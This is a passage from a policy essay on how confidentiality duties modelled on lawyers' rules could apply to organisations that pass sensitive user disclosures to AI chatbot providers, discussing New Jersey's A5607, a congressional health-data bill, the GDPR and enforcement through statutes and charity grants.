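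New Jersey's A5607, a pending bill introduced in October and based on the EPIC model, comes closer to confidentiality. According to Giella's *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026), it would restrict the use of chat logs for advertising, training and profiling, and generally limit their retention to two years. It treats a chatbot as a consumer product, so a company could be liable for injuring a user even if it had taken all reasonable care, whereas lawyers need only make reasonable efforts to protect information. The bill is therefore stricter than the professional model about injury, but two years is a long time to keep what users disclose in confidence. In Congress, a bill from Elizabeth Warren and Mary Gay Scanlon targets the sale of health data given to AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). It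 would not stop a charity from uploading that data.

The professional model would add least in Europe, where a contract with the provider is already compulsory. Even there, deployers would have to ask whether a particular document should go to a provider at all. The GDPR has a similar principle of data minimisation, but lawyers' rules give the person handling the file a more practical way to apply it. Like a lawyer's duty, the model would also protect people after they die, which the GDPR does not do. This protection might matter a good deal to a widow whose husband had confided in a debt adviser.

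American deployers would gain much more. A state could require any organisation that handles sensitive personal information to have a contract with its AI provider like the one HIPAA requires, with free standard terms for small organisations. It could add the rule against using confidences to harm the person who gave them, but only for organisations that invite people to confide, such as debt charities, counselling services and companion apps. An employer or letting agency would have to handle the text securely and warn people honestly about who can read it.

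Confidentiality duties could be enforced against organisations that have no professional licence to lose. A statute could set a fixed sum for each breach, because people whose information leaks can rarely prove a financial loss. Charities' funders could make the same duties a condition of their grants and check compliance at renewal. A charity that could lose next year's grant has nearly as much reason to protect confidential information as a solicitor who could lose her licence.
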